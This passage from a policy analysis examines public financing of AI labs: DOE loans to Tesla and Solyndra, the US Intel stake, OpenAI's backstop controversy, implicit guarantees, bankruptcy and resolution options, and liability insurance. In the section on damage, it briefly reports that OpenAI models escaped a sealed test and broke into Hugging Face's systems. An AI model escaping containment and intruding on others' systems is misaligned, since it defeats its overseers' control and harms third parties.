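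Tesla borrowed $465 million from a different Energy Department programme in January 2010 to develop its Model S and equip a factory. It paid roughly the government's own borrowing rate. The department also received warrants to buy about 3.1 million Tesla shares at roughly $7.50 each. The warrants were meant to encourage early repayment, so the department couldn't use them before December 2018 and would lose them if Tesla repaid early. Tesla repaid the whole loan in May 2013, nine years ahead of schedule, and the warrants lapsed.

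Tesla's shares cost about $87 on the day it repaid its loan. If the department had been able to exercise its warrants then, it would have gained about $245 million, nearly half of what it lost on Solyndra. At the share price of about $333 at the end of 2018, the same warrants would have been worth $1.0 billion, almost twice the Solyndra loss. By contrast, charging Tesla interest at one percentage point above the department's own borrowing costs would have earned less than $5 million a year, and would have taken more than a century to make up for Solyndra.

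Chrysler also repaid years early, but the Treasury kept its warrants after the repayment. That difference in the contract was worth $311 million to the Treasury in 1983 and would have been worth far more on Tesla. The mistake looks a little worse in hindsight than it was, because nobody knew in 2010 that Tesla would succeed, and a company with good prospects might have refused a loan that required it to give up a large share of its future value. But a public lender that finances several risky companies has to earn something extra from the ones that succeed, or accept that the programme is a subsidy.

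The department's programmes did better overall than Solyndra's failure suggests. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported an expected lifetime cost of $2.2 billion on about $28 billion of loans and guarantees. Defaults accounted for $807 million of that cost.

These two companies are the closest earlier cases to an independent AI lab. Both were young, had little profit and needed expensive equipment before they could sell much. Solyndra lost its advantage within two years because competitors' prices fell, and cheap open-weight models could undercut a lab in the same way. The main difference is size. The Energy Department could absorb a loss of $528 million, but a loan large enough to matter to OpenAI might exceed the department's entire $28 billion portfolio.

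### How the Intel deal worked

Intel was struggling in 2025 but was not about to go bankrupt. It had won grants under the CHIPS Act and a military chip programme called Secure Enclave that it had not yet received. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the Trump administration stopped the remaining CHIPS payments in March 2025 to renegotiate them. In August, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Trump later said he had asked Tan for 10% of the company when they met on 11 August. According to its minutes, Intel's board found the proposed terms unattractive, but it approved them within days.

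Intel said the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. The government paid with $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program, so Intel received no money beyond what it had already been awarded. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, which gave the government an immediate paper gain of $1.9 billion (Price and Liedtke, 2025, *Trump's Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*).

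The government's Intel shares give it no board seat and no special right to information. It must also vote with Intel's board on most matters, which protects the existing managers. In a contest that requires a majority of all votes, the board starts with the government's 9.9% and needs about 44.5% of the rest.

The government also received a five-year warrant for another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At late November's share price, using it would cost the other shareholders roughly $8 billion, so the warrant works as a penalty for selling the foundry, which the government wants to keep under Intel's control.

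In exchange, the government gave up two rights attached to the $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had already received. It could have reclaimed the money in some circumstances and taken part of any unexpectedly large profits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, also found that about a third of the shares were still in escrow, to be held until Intel reached milestones in the Pentagon's programme.

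Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the company's board and the Commerce Department in March 2026. He alleges that the directors gave away about $11 billion of stock for nothing meaningful in return (The D&O Diary, *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes*, 2026). Intel says the board negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants, and the Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act permits the deal. A judge will hear the case on 10 December (Stan, *Rejection will have consequences*, 2026).

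For an AI lab, the voting terms matter more than the price. A government stake on Intel's terms would let the public share in the lab's gains, but it would give officials no new information about the lab's models and would require them to vote with the lab's board.

### Does Intel's share price show that the deal worked?

Intel's shares reached a record close of $140.94 on 22 June 2026, when the government's holding was worth about $61 billion. The shares fell 29% on 30 October after a disappointing forecast, and by 6 November the holding was worth about $24 billion, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). On 27 November it was worth almost $25 billion, about $16 billion more than the government paid, though the gain will remain on paper until the government sells.

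A rising share price doesn't show how a company would have done without government support. Suppose the state buys $10 billion of shares in a lab and they double in value. If private investors would have bought the same shares on the same terms, the lab would have grown just as much without the state, and the $10 billion gain would have gone to those investors instead. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on their first day, although the company had raised its money without any government help.

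Private investors were also willing to buy Intel shares. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of them at $23.28 each, nearly 14% more than the government had paid a month earlier. This suggests Intel could have raised money elsewhere. However, Nvidia may have invested partly to please the White House, or because it thought the government would now protect Intel. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) cites reports that the White House had pressed Nvidia and SpaceX to work with Intel.

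The whole chip industry was also booming. Lincicome, who works at the Cato Institute and opposes such stakes, cites the institute's estimate that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August 2026 if its shares had only matched the industry's growth over the year. Lincicome attributes some of the difference to Tan's management and much of it to political favour. The estimate can't show how much each contributed, and Intel's shares have fallen a long way since. Phillips notes that Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78% in the latest quarter, so at least part of the recovery came from customer demand.

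Political help for a company can raise the price of the government's shares in it at other companies' expense. In August 2025, Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple's chief executive to have chips made in Intel's factories, while Apple was asking for an exemption from tariffs. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. If Apple accepted worse or more expensive chips as a result, its customers and shareholders paid for part of the government's gain.

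### A portfolio of 41 companies

By 1 December 2026, the federal government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), which also named Nvidia as a possible next one. In October, the Cato Institute counted 40, while the Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 because it also included deals by the US International Development Finance Corporation. Ehsan (2026) explained in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that some of these stakes are only letters of intent, which come before a final contract.

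Earlier in 2026, CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, the council's public tracker, put the total at $26.7 billion across thirty deals. Intel made up a third of it. Most of the rest are in critical minerals, chips, energy and quantum computing. The terms vary a great deal:

- **MP Materials:** The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in this rare-earth producer. The shares pay a 7% dividend and convert into ordinary ones at $30.03. The government also promised a minimum price for the company's minerals, well above the market price.
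- **GlobalFoundries:** The government's stake in this chip maker is due to rise from about 3% to about 7%, as part of a plan in which Japan finances two new factories.
- **Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems:** In October, these two fusion companies signed letters of intent for research awards of up to $175 million and $85 million. The Commerce Department would receive non-voting shares in both.

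U.S. Steel is the unusual case, because the government holds only a golden share. Trump made it a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in June 2025. The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder* describes it as giving the president extensive control over operations. Later that year, the administration used it to make U.S. Steel keep running an old Illinois plant the company wanted to idle, which benefited the plant's workers. A golden share in an AI lab that was meant to cover safety could be used the same way, because officials with a broad veto can also use it to protect jobs in a politically important state.

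Nobody outside the government can easily check this portfolio. Roytburg found no single official list in July. At least four agencies hold the stakes, and only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares. Companies not listed on a stock exchange don't have to publish the terms. Budget documents didn't show the rise in Intel's value either, because federal budget rules barely provide for recording gains on shares.

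TARP had much stronger supervision. Its special inspector general reported to Congress every quarter, a congressional panel reviewed its decisions, and the Government Accountability Office audited it. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't learning how companies used the money. The current stakes have no comparable system. The council's Jonathan Hillman told Roytburg that the real test would be whether Washington could manage its growing portfolio over the long run.

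Several officials or their relatives have links to companies in the portfolio. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm backs Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that received Pentagon support. Lutnick's former investment firm has ties to USA Rare Earth, in which the government now owns shares. Accounts in the president's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House says the president's children manage his assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading. These links don't prove that anyone received a favour, but the public can't rule it out without published terms and reasons for each deal.

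A state that is both shareholder and customer has a conflict of interest even if no official gains personally. Three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket-motor business, the company won two missile contracts that it called its largest ever. L3Harris may well have been the best supplier, but a losing competitor would have reason to wonder whether the government had favored its own investment. So would an AI lab bidding for government work against a rival that the government partly owned.

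Apart from Intel, the portfolio had earned little by August 2026, and several companies' shares were below the price the government had paid, according to Lincicome. The programme's reputation for profit therefore depends almost entirely on Intel. Low returns aren't surprising after about a year, especially from mines and factories that take years to build.

### Do governments rescue companies with political connections?

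In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006), Faccio, Masulis and McConnell studied 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries between 1997 and 2002. They counted a company as connected if a top executive or a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes was a head of state, minister or member of parliament, or had close ties to one. They matched each connected company with an unconnected one of similar size, usually in the same industry and country.

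Governments rescued 51 of the connected companies (11.3%) and 20 of the others (4.4%). Connected companies didn't get into trouble noticeably more often, so the difference arose mainly because governments were more likely to rescue them when they did. After adjusting for size, debt, profits and other factors, Faccio and colleagues still estimated that governments rescued 4.9% of connected companies and 2.2% of others in countries that hadn't received loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, and 18.8% and 9.2% in countries that had.

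The rescued companies with connections also did worse afterwards. Two years later, their return on assets was 6.2 percentage points below that of similar companies, while rescued companies without connections had slightly overtaken their own peers. The connected companies' debts averaged 52% of assets, compared with 26% for the unconnected ones. Lenders may have kept lending because they expected another rescue, though Faccio and colleagues couldn't rule out political pressure on the banks. The comparison with unconnected companies is based on only about 15 rescues.

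These results need care when applied to American AI labs. A third of the connected companies that governments rescued were Malaysian, although the overall result holds without them. Only ten of the connected companies were American, and the government rescued one of them. The study also can't prove that connections caused the rescues, since companies that attract politicians may be more important in ways the data don't measure.

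The study also tested separately whether government shareholding made a rescue more likely. The estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, so the evidence is stronger for personal ties between companies and politicians than for state ownership. A small public holding in OpenAI might not change its chance of rescue, but close relations between its executives and the White House might, whether or not the government owned shares.

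*Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025), a review of later research, found that political ties generally raise a company's value through cheaper debt, government contracts, weaker enforcement and bailouts, but can harm the company in periods of political disruption. If a lab gave shares to one administration to win its goodwill, the next one could treat it as an opponent's ally.

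## Do AI labs have a government backstop, and should a failing one be rescued?

No US law or published contract obliges the federal government to pay a frontier lab's debts. Whether it would do so anyway became a public controversy in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke in favour of a federal backstop and the company denied the next day that it wanted one.

### What OpenAI asked for

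At a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November, Friar hoped that banks, private equity firms and governments would all help pay for chips, and described the government's part as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). When the interviewer asked whether that meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly," but added that there was nothing to announce.

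Friar gave two reasons for wanting a guarantee. It would lower the interest rate and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a purchase that a company can pay for with borrowed money. If lenders would finance 60% of a chip order without a guarantee and 80% with one, a lab with $4 billion of its own could buy $20 billion of chips with the guarantee instead of $10 billion. But the lab's own money would then cover losses only up to 20% of the chips' value, instead of 40%.

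Friar retracted the remark the same day, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. On 6 November, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories, and that if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail and other companies should serve its customers (CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025)). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout that day. He counted at least five major American developers and expected the others to replace any that failed, according to Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*. Instead, he offered to make permitting and power generation easier.

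OpenAI had already asked the government for more than Altman's statement suggested. In May 2025, its head of US policy urged the Energy Department to offer newer data-centre builders low-interest loans, guaranteed purchases and an "AI Supercomputer loan facility" that would pool money from several agencies (Park, 2025). None of these is a guarantee of private loans, so Altman's denial may have been literally true. But a government can lose as much by lending to a data centre as by guaranteeing a bank's loan to it.

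On 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) asked the White House science office to work with Congress to extend a chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres and servers. The credit is worth 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Lehane also asked for loans and guarantees, but these were for manufacturers and power-grid suppliers.

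| Who would benefit directly | What OpenAI requested or discussed | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre builders | Cheap federal loans, guaranteed purchases, shared costs | May 2025 |
| Data centres and AI server makers | The 35% tax credit | October 2025 |
| Makers of grid equipment, metals and chip inputs | Grants, loans and loan guarantees | October 2025 |
| Builders of power lines | Federal loans and grants | October 2025 |
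| Buyers of AI chips | A federal backstop, retracted the same day | November 2025 |
| Chip factories | Loan guarantees | Disclosed in November 2025 |

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks on 18 November to ask whether the administration had planned any "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she accused OpenAI of seeking loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act for its data centres, but Lehane had suggested using that law for manufacturers. Park's filing from May better supports Warren's broader suspicion that OpenAI wanted public credit for data centres.

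### What support exists now

Most existing support goes to the companies around the labs. The tax credit helps chip factories, although the 2025 law that raised it to 35% still requires construction to start by 31 December 2026. Companies can also deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it. A profitable cloud company that buys $10 billion of chips therefore gets its tax savings in the first year instead of over about five, which is worth roughly $350 million at a 10% interest rate. An unprofitable lab gains little at first.

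The Energy Department lends to power projects that serve data centres. In November 2025, it lent $1 billion to Constellation to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. If demand from AI collapsed, the government could lose money on such a loan only if the power plant then couldn't pay its debts. More than 30 states also waive sales tax on data-centre equipment.

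AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* argues that public funds and rule changes of this kind already amount to a bailout, because they will protect companies if private investors pull back. These measures are subsidies, but a bailout saves a company that can't pay its debts, and a lab near bankruptcy could not count on any of these programmes to repay its lenders. A tax deduction, for example, is worth most to a profitable company.

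### Do lenders already expect a rescue?

Economists use comparisons to estimate how much an implicit guarantee lowers a company's interest rate, because they can't observe the rate the same company would pay if a rescue were impossible.

One method compares large banks with smaller ones that seem equally risky. If a small bank pays 6.0% on its bonds and a large one pays 5.7%, the difference may reflect an expected rescue. On $1 trillion of debt, that difference would save the large bank $3 billion a year. The economists Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton found that the largest US financial companies had an average advantage of about 0.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2012, with a peak above one percentage point during the financial crisis.

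Large companies can also borrow cheaply for ordinary reasons, such as having bonds that are easy to resell. Acharya and colleagues therefore checked whether lenders charged companies more as they became riskier. Most financial companies did pay clearly more, but the largest ones did not, and size made no such difference in other industries. This pattern is better evidence that lenders expected a rescue than the average gap in borrowing costs alone.

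Another method uses credit ratings. Agencies often rate a bank once on its own finances and again with likely government help included, and economists can estimate how much interest the better rating saves the bank. Using this method for large banks in many countries, Kenichi Ueda and Beatrice Weder di Mauro estimated a saving of about 0.6 percentage points at the end of 2007 and 0.8 two years later.

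The advantage from an implicit guarantee varies over time. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office found that it had shrunk or reversed for large American banks since the financial crisis. In most of its statistical models, however, the advantage would return if credit risk rose to crisis levels. An implicit guarantee can therefore be very valuable in bad years even if it has almost no visible effect in good ones.

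There is no established estimate of how much AI labs benefit from any expectation of a government rescue. One would be hard to make because the independent labs have no long record of traded bonds, and there is no comparable group of labs that clearly could not expect a rescue. The denials of November 2025 are a poor test. If investors had been counting on federal help, bonds that depended on OpenAI should have fallen, but technology shares were falling that week anyway, and investors may not have believed the denials.

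Bond prices show that any rescue investors expect is far from complete. In November 2026, bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, roughly 13 percentage points more than the US government was paying to borrow (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). If bondholders expected to recover 40% after a default, a one-in-five chance of default each year would explain the whole gap. CoreWeave isn't a lab, and some of the yield must compensate lenders for bearing risk, but they clearly don't treat its debt as equivalent to the government's.

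### What would happen if a lab couldn't pay?

A failing lab would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which stops creditors from collecting old debts while the company keeps operating. Its models could stay online as long as it paid for the computing it used from then on.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $40 billion a year. It spends $25 billion on serving customers, $30 billion on training new models, and $15 billion on old debts and unneeded capacity, so it loses $30 billion a year. In bankruptcy, it could stop paying the $15 billion and cut training to $10 billion, leaving a surplus of $5 billion. The shareholders would probably lose everything, but customers might notice little at first. Anthropic's service could probably survive this way, since the company spent less than half of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026. A lab that charged customers less than it cost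 to serve them would have to raise prices or shut down.

The lab could also sell its better computing contracts to a buyer able to meet the obligations, often even if the contracts forbid a transfer. If it had reserved a billion hours of chip time at $2 an hour and the market price was $3, the contract would be worth $1 billion to a buyer. If the market price had dropped to $1, the lab would abandon the contract. The supplier would then have a $1 billion claim against a bankrupt company and chips it could rent out only at half the old price. The lab's failure would itself push prices down by releasing so much capacity.

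Its other main asset would be its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A rival lab might pay the most for them, but competition authorities could object, and export controls and investment screening would discourage foreign buyers. A slow sale would also destroy much of their value. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading closed ones, so after a six-month court process the weights might be no better than those anyone can download for free.

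If a lab failed, cloud companies would lose part of what it owed them, the value of any shares they held in it, and a very large customer. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That figure includes future leases and purchases, so most of it would not become losses if one lab failed. If 5% did, the losses would be $200 billion, more than a quarter of what the four biggest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. The cloud companies could survive that, but they would probably cancel orders, and some builders and chip suppliers that depended on those orders might fail.

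The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" financing makes stress in one part of the system more likely to spread. For example, investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses. The Bank also noted that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to a shock, so they might find a rescue hardest to afford in a crisis.

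Recent falls in share prices have spread less than this might suggest. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, and the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. In July, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, lost 67% and then sold nearly all its shares to the trading firm Citadel Securities. Private investors can evidently take large losses on shares without causing a wider crisis. Losses on debt are more dangerous, because a lender that isn't repaid may be unable to pay its own creditors.

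*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) distinguishes a technology slump like the one that began in 2000 from a wider crash like that of 2008. Even the slump would do harm. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs in the earlier one, and an equivalent fall in share prices now could cost American households more than $20 trillion. Ramzanali fears the wider crash because so much of the borrowing is hidden and connected. Part of the argument is already out of date, because it contrasts trillions of dollars of investment with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of only $4 billion, and Anthropic now takes in about four times that in a single quarter.

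### How state taxpayers could end up paying

Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, describes how AI losses could reach taxpayers without a vote on a bailout. Private credit, the $3 trillion business of lending by investment firms rather than banks, has financed many data centres. Private equity companies own many of the lenders. They also own life insurers with at least $1.5 trillion in assets, and they use policyholders' money to make such loans.

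Dayen draws on research by Andrew Granato and Pranjal Drall. In 2024, insurers owned by private equity put 49.5% of their new investments into privately placed assets, compared with about 14% at other life insurers. Granato and Drall estimate that default rates above 15% on private credit could make insurers insolvent.

When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders and then charge the surviving insurers. In 44 states, those insurers can recover the charge through tax credits over several years. Suppose a failed insurer is $8 billion short on the policies that the funds cover. The other insurers pay it, then deduct $1.6 billion a year from their state taxes for five years. The states lose $8 billion, or about $6.9 billion in today's money at 5% interest, and the insurers lose only the interest on the money until they recover it. States cap the protection, commonly at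 $250,000 for an annuity, so some savers would lose money too, contrary to Dayen's claim that the funds cover all of a failed insurer's liabilities.

One lab's failure probably wouldn't be enough to cause this. If data-centre loans made up a tenth of an insurer's private credit and all of them defaulted, the default rate would still reach only 10%. Private credit also includes many loans to software companies, some of which are struggling because AI can now do what their products did. An insurer could therefore lose money whether AI succeeds or fails, but it is less likely to suffer the heaviest losses on both kinds of loan at once. The danger is greatest if cheap open models hurt the labs and the software companies at the same time.

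This is the closest thing to an existing public backstop for AI lending, though it protects policyholders and doesn't directly benefit the lab. Granato and Drall would charge insurers and their private equity owners in advance, much as banks pay for deposit insurance. The charge could rise with the risk of an insurer's loans, which would give the owners a reason to avoid the riskiest ones.

### Would a lab qualify for an emergency loan?

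The traditional rule for central banks in a panic, which goes back to the nineteenth-century journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely, but only to solvent borrowers, against good collateral and at a penalty rate. A solvent bank can still fail because it uses deposits to make loans that last years, while depositors can withdraw their money in a day. A short loan lets the bank survive until the panic ends.

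Unlike a bank, an AI lab has no depositors who might all withdraw their money at once. It runs out of money when it spends more than it earns and investors stop covering the gap, so a public loan would usually pay for continuing losses rather than stop a panic. Lending OpenAI $20 billion at 12% would add $2.4 billion a year in interest without making the business more profitable.

A solvent lab might still need help if all financial markets froze, as they nearly did in 2008. Even a profitable lab could fail if a large loan fell due while nobody was lending. Anthropic has little reason to fear this because it holds so much cash. Officials would find it hard to tell a solvent lab from an insolvent one during a crash, because most of a lab's value lies in profits it hasn't yet made.

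A lab would also have weak collateral, even if it owned its chips. If $10 billion of chips lost 30% of their value in a year and a slump then halved resale prices, they would sell for $3.5 billion, so a careful lender would lend no more than that. Model weights are worse collateral because they lose value even faster, and a government might stop a lender from selling them to the highest bidder if the model can carry out cyberattacks.

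The penalty rate should be higher than what a borrower pays in normal times, so that companies turn to the state only when private lenders have stopped lending. Some investors already earn 10% on debt linked to Anthropic, so a rate of 5% would be a subsidy.

American law includes a version of this rule. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans to companies outside banking only through a programme with broad eligibility and with the Treasury secretary's approval. It can't lend to an insolvent company or design a programme to save a particular company from bankruptcy. The Fed's regulations require at least five companies to be eligible. Sacks's count of American labs would just meet that number, but a programme meant to save OpenAI would still be illegal. PERI's *No More Bailouts* argues that Wall Street lobbying left the Act "riddled with loopholes". Congress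 can also always authorise a rescue itself.

Bagehot's rule doesn't account for the harm a failure does to everyone else. If hospitals and power companies couldn't function without one lab's models, a government might reasonably pay to keep that lab running even if it were insolvent. The government would then have to show that rescuing the company was cheaper than keeping only the service running.

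### Saving the service without saving the shareholders

The simplest alternative is ordinary bankruptcy with a temporary public loan. Suppose the lab described earlier pauses all training, but customers panic and its annual revenue falls from $40 billion to $20 billion. If serving customers still costs $25 billion a year, the lab will need $2.5 billion to keep the service running for six months. A court can rank a new loan ahead of most older debts, so the government would have a good chance of being repaid. If the lab owed $100 billion, guaranteeing all its debts would put 40 times as much public money at risk. Private lenders often make such loans, and the government would need to lend only if none of them would.

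Court proceedings are slower than the procedure for failed banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can close a bank on a Friday, move its deposits and sound assets into a temporary "bridge bank", and reopen it on Monday. The old shareholders and many creditors are left with claims on the failed bank. Dodd-Frank created a similar procedure for large financial companies, but AI labs aren't financial companies, so they don't qualify.

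Congress could write a version for labs. An agency would take over a failing lab's customer contracts, models and essential staff. For perhaps 90 days, computing suppliers couldn't cut off service as long as the agency paid for new use. Each lab would prepare a plan in advance listing its critical customers and the computing they need. A yearly levy of 0.5% of revenue could help fund the system. Anthropic would owe about $340 million a year at its third-quarter revenue pace. The agency would need staff who could run a frontier model, and recruiting them might take years.

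A government could also let the lab fail and make emergency loans to the banks and insurers that had lent to it. This would keep credit available to the rest of the economy, while the lab's shareholders received nothing. But if lenders expected this help, they would charge labs too little interest, which would recreate the implicit guarantee, as full payment to AIG's trading partners showed. Lending the banks and insurers only $80 against every $100 of sound assets would reduce the problem but not remove it.

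Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies or the financial firms that backed them, and wants the public to receive something, such as shares, in return for any relief. Congress could instead buy abandoned data centres and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. Paying the original cost would bail out the owner, but a site that cost $10 billion could be a bargain at $3 billion, since the building and its power connection would remain useful after the chips became obsolete.

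### Should the government take over a failed lab?

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors abandon them. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, with pay in line with the civil service. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices. Executives and investors would not leave with generous payouts.

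Taking over a lab after it collapses would avoid much of the legal and financial difficulty of seizing a healthy one, because shares in a bankrupt company are worth almost nothing and the government could buy the models and equipment at a court sale. Schneier and Sanders also point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and argue that a public lab could publish more of its work and waste less on competing training runs.

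Running the lab would cost far more than buying it. At the rate of its latest quarterly loss, OpenAI would lose $54 billion a year, more than a quarter of the roughly $200 billion Congress currently spends on research and development. A public agency could spend less by training fewer models, but civil service pay would drive many researchers to Google or Meta.

Schneier and Sanders think the labs may fail partly because their models are so alike that nobody can charge much for them. If so, the public would have less need to preserve a failed lab, because its customers could switch to another lab or to a free model. Their proposal makes most sense if all the independent labs fail together, or if the public wants an AI developer with different aims from those of private companies. In the second case, Congress could fund a public lab now without waiting for a crash. Investors have also not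 rejected Anthropic, whose record listing came three months after the proposal appeared.

### Would lenders believe a promise of no rescue?

Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution on 28 October 2026 that opposes federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that become insolvent by investing in them. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, reports that the failed companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy. The resolution also calls for direct help to households, protection for retirement savings, more disclosure of AI debts, and penalties for executives who broke the law. It is nonbinding, so it would not change any law. PERI wants Congress to pass a binding version that requires bankruptcy for failing AI companies and their creditors and forbids using federal money to support them.

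The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Matthew Scherer, answers arguments that AI companies might make for a rescue. Scherer argues that the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that its collapse would spread less than a banking collapse, and that other policies would handle the consequences better. His claim about strategic importance is hard to accept now that governments treat frontier models as a matter of national security. The comparison with banks is more convincing, because a lab doesn't hold people's deposits or process their wages. Scherer also warns about "covert" bailouts, such as relief from taxes or other legal duties, which a ban on loans and share purchases wouldn't cover.

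Some on the right also oppose a rescue. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) compares Washington's growing involvement with the 2008 bailouts and blames Republicans for leading it.

A government that has good reason to promise now that it won't rescue anyone may still have good reason to break that promise in a crisis. Suppose letting a lab fail would cost the economy $50 billion and a rescue would cost $20 billion. Officials could then save a net $30 billion by breaking the promise. Lenders can do the same calculation in advance, so they may lend as if the promise didn't exist. In March 2023, federal deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, yet officials protected every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank within three days of its failure.

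A few weeks after Sacks said that other labs would replace a failed one, he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "we can't afford to go backwards". These statements are compatible, since a government can let one lab fail and still refuse to let the whole industry collapse. But together they give labs a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, because the government might rescue a lab that fails along with all the others but not one that fails alone. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Semafor, says public backstops are the "natural endpoint" if Washington really believes that its survival depends on beating China in AI.

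Congress could make the promise not to rescue a lab more believable by making failure less expensive. If backup suppliers and a tested procedure for taking over the service cut the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion, refusing the $20 billion rescue would be cheaper even during a crisis. The disclosure that Casar and Waters want would help too, because officials who don't know which banks and insurers have lent to a lab will be afraid to let it fail.

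## Should governments cover the damage that AI might cause?

A loan guarantee protects a lab's lenders. A government could also promise to pay the people an AI system harms, whether or not the lab has run out of money. These promises cover different risks, because a lab can cause an enormous accident while it has few debts, or go bankrupt without injuring anyone.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the wider community's defences, but OpenAI hadn't agreed, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, pointed out that the price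 of an AI product doesn't reflect the risk of harm to third parties.

Liability law could make labs pay for such harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks prefer it to new safety rules, but that courts have few precedents for deciding whether a rogue AI agent's developer or its user should pay. Liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, so Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance probably wouldn't make labs bear the cost of harm unless the law held them liable.

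### When the damage is larger than the company

Suppose a lab has $20 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of damage a year on average, so it is worth buying. But the lab can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the measure would save it only $100 million a year on average. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can't make it pay money it doesn't have.

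A lab that could pay the full $100 billion would have good reason to buy the measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether labs could pay a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. Many start-ups would go bankrupt, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

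Anthropic's finances have improved greatly since Trout put its value at about $60 billion, a twenty-fifth of its value at the November 2026 offer price. With roughly $265 billion available after its listing, it could pay claims of $20 billion, and perhaps $100 billion. But it has promised much of that money to computing suppliers. A terrible accident might drive away customers and investors just as the claims arrived, and in a bankruptcy the victims would generally have the same priority as unpaid suppliers.

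Trout concluded that large labs might take too little care mainly for reasons other than limited assets: they are racing for market share, their rivals also benefit from their safety research, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Insurance money would do little about these problems unless the insurer also changed how the lab behaved.

### How the US insures nuclear accidents

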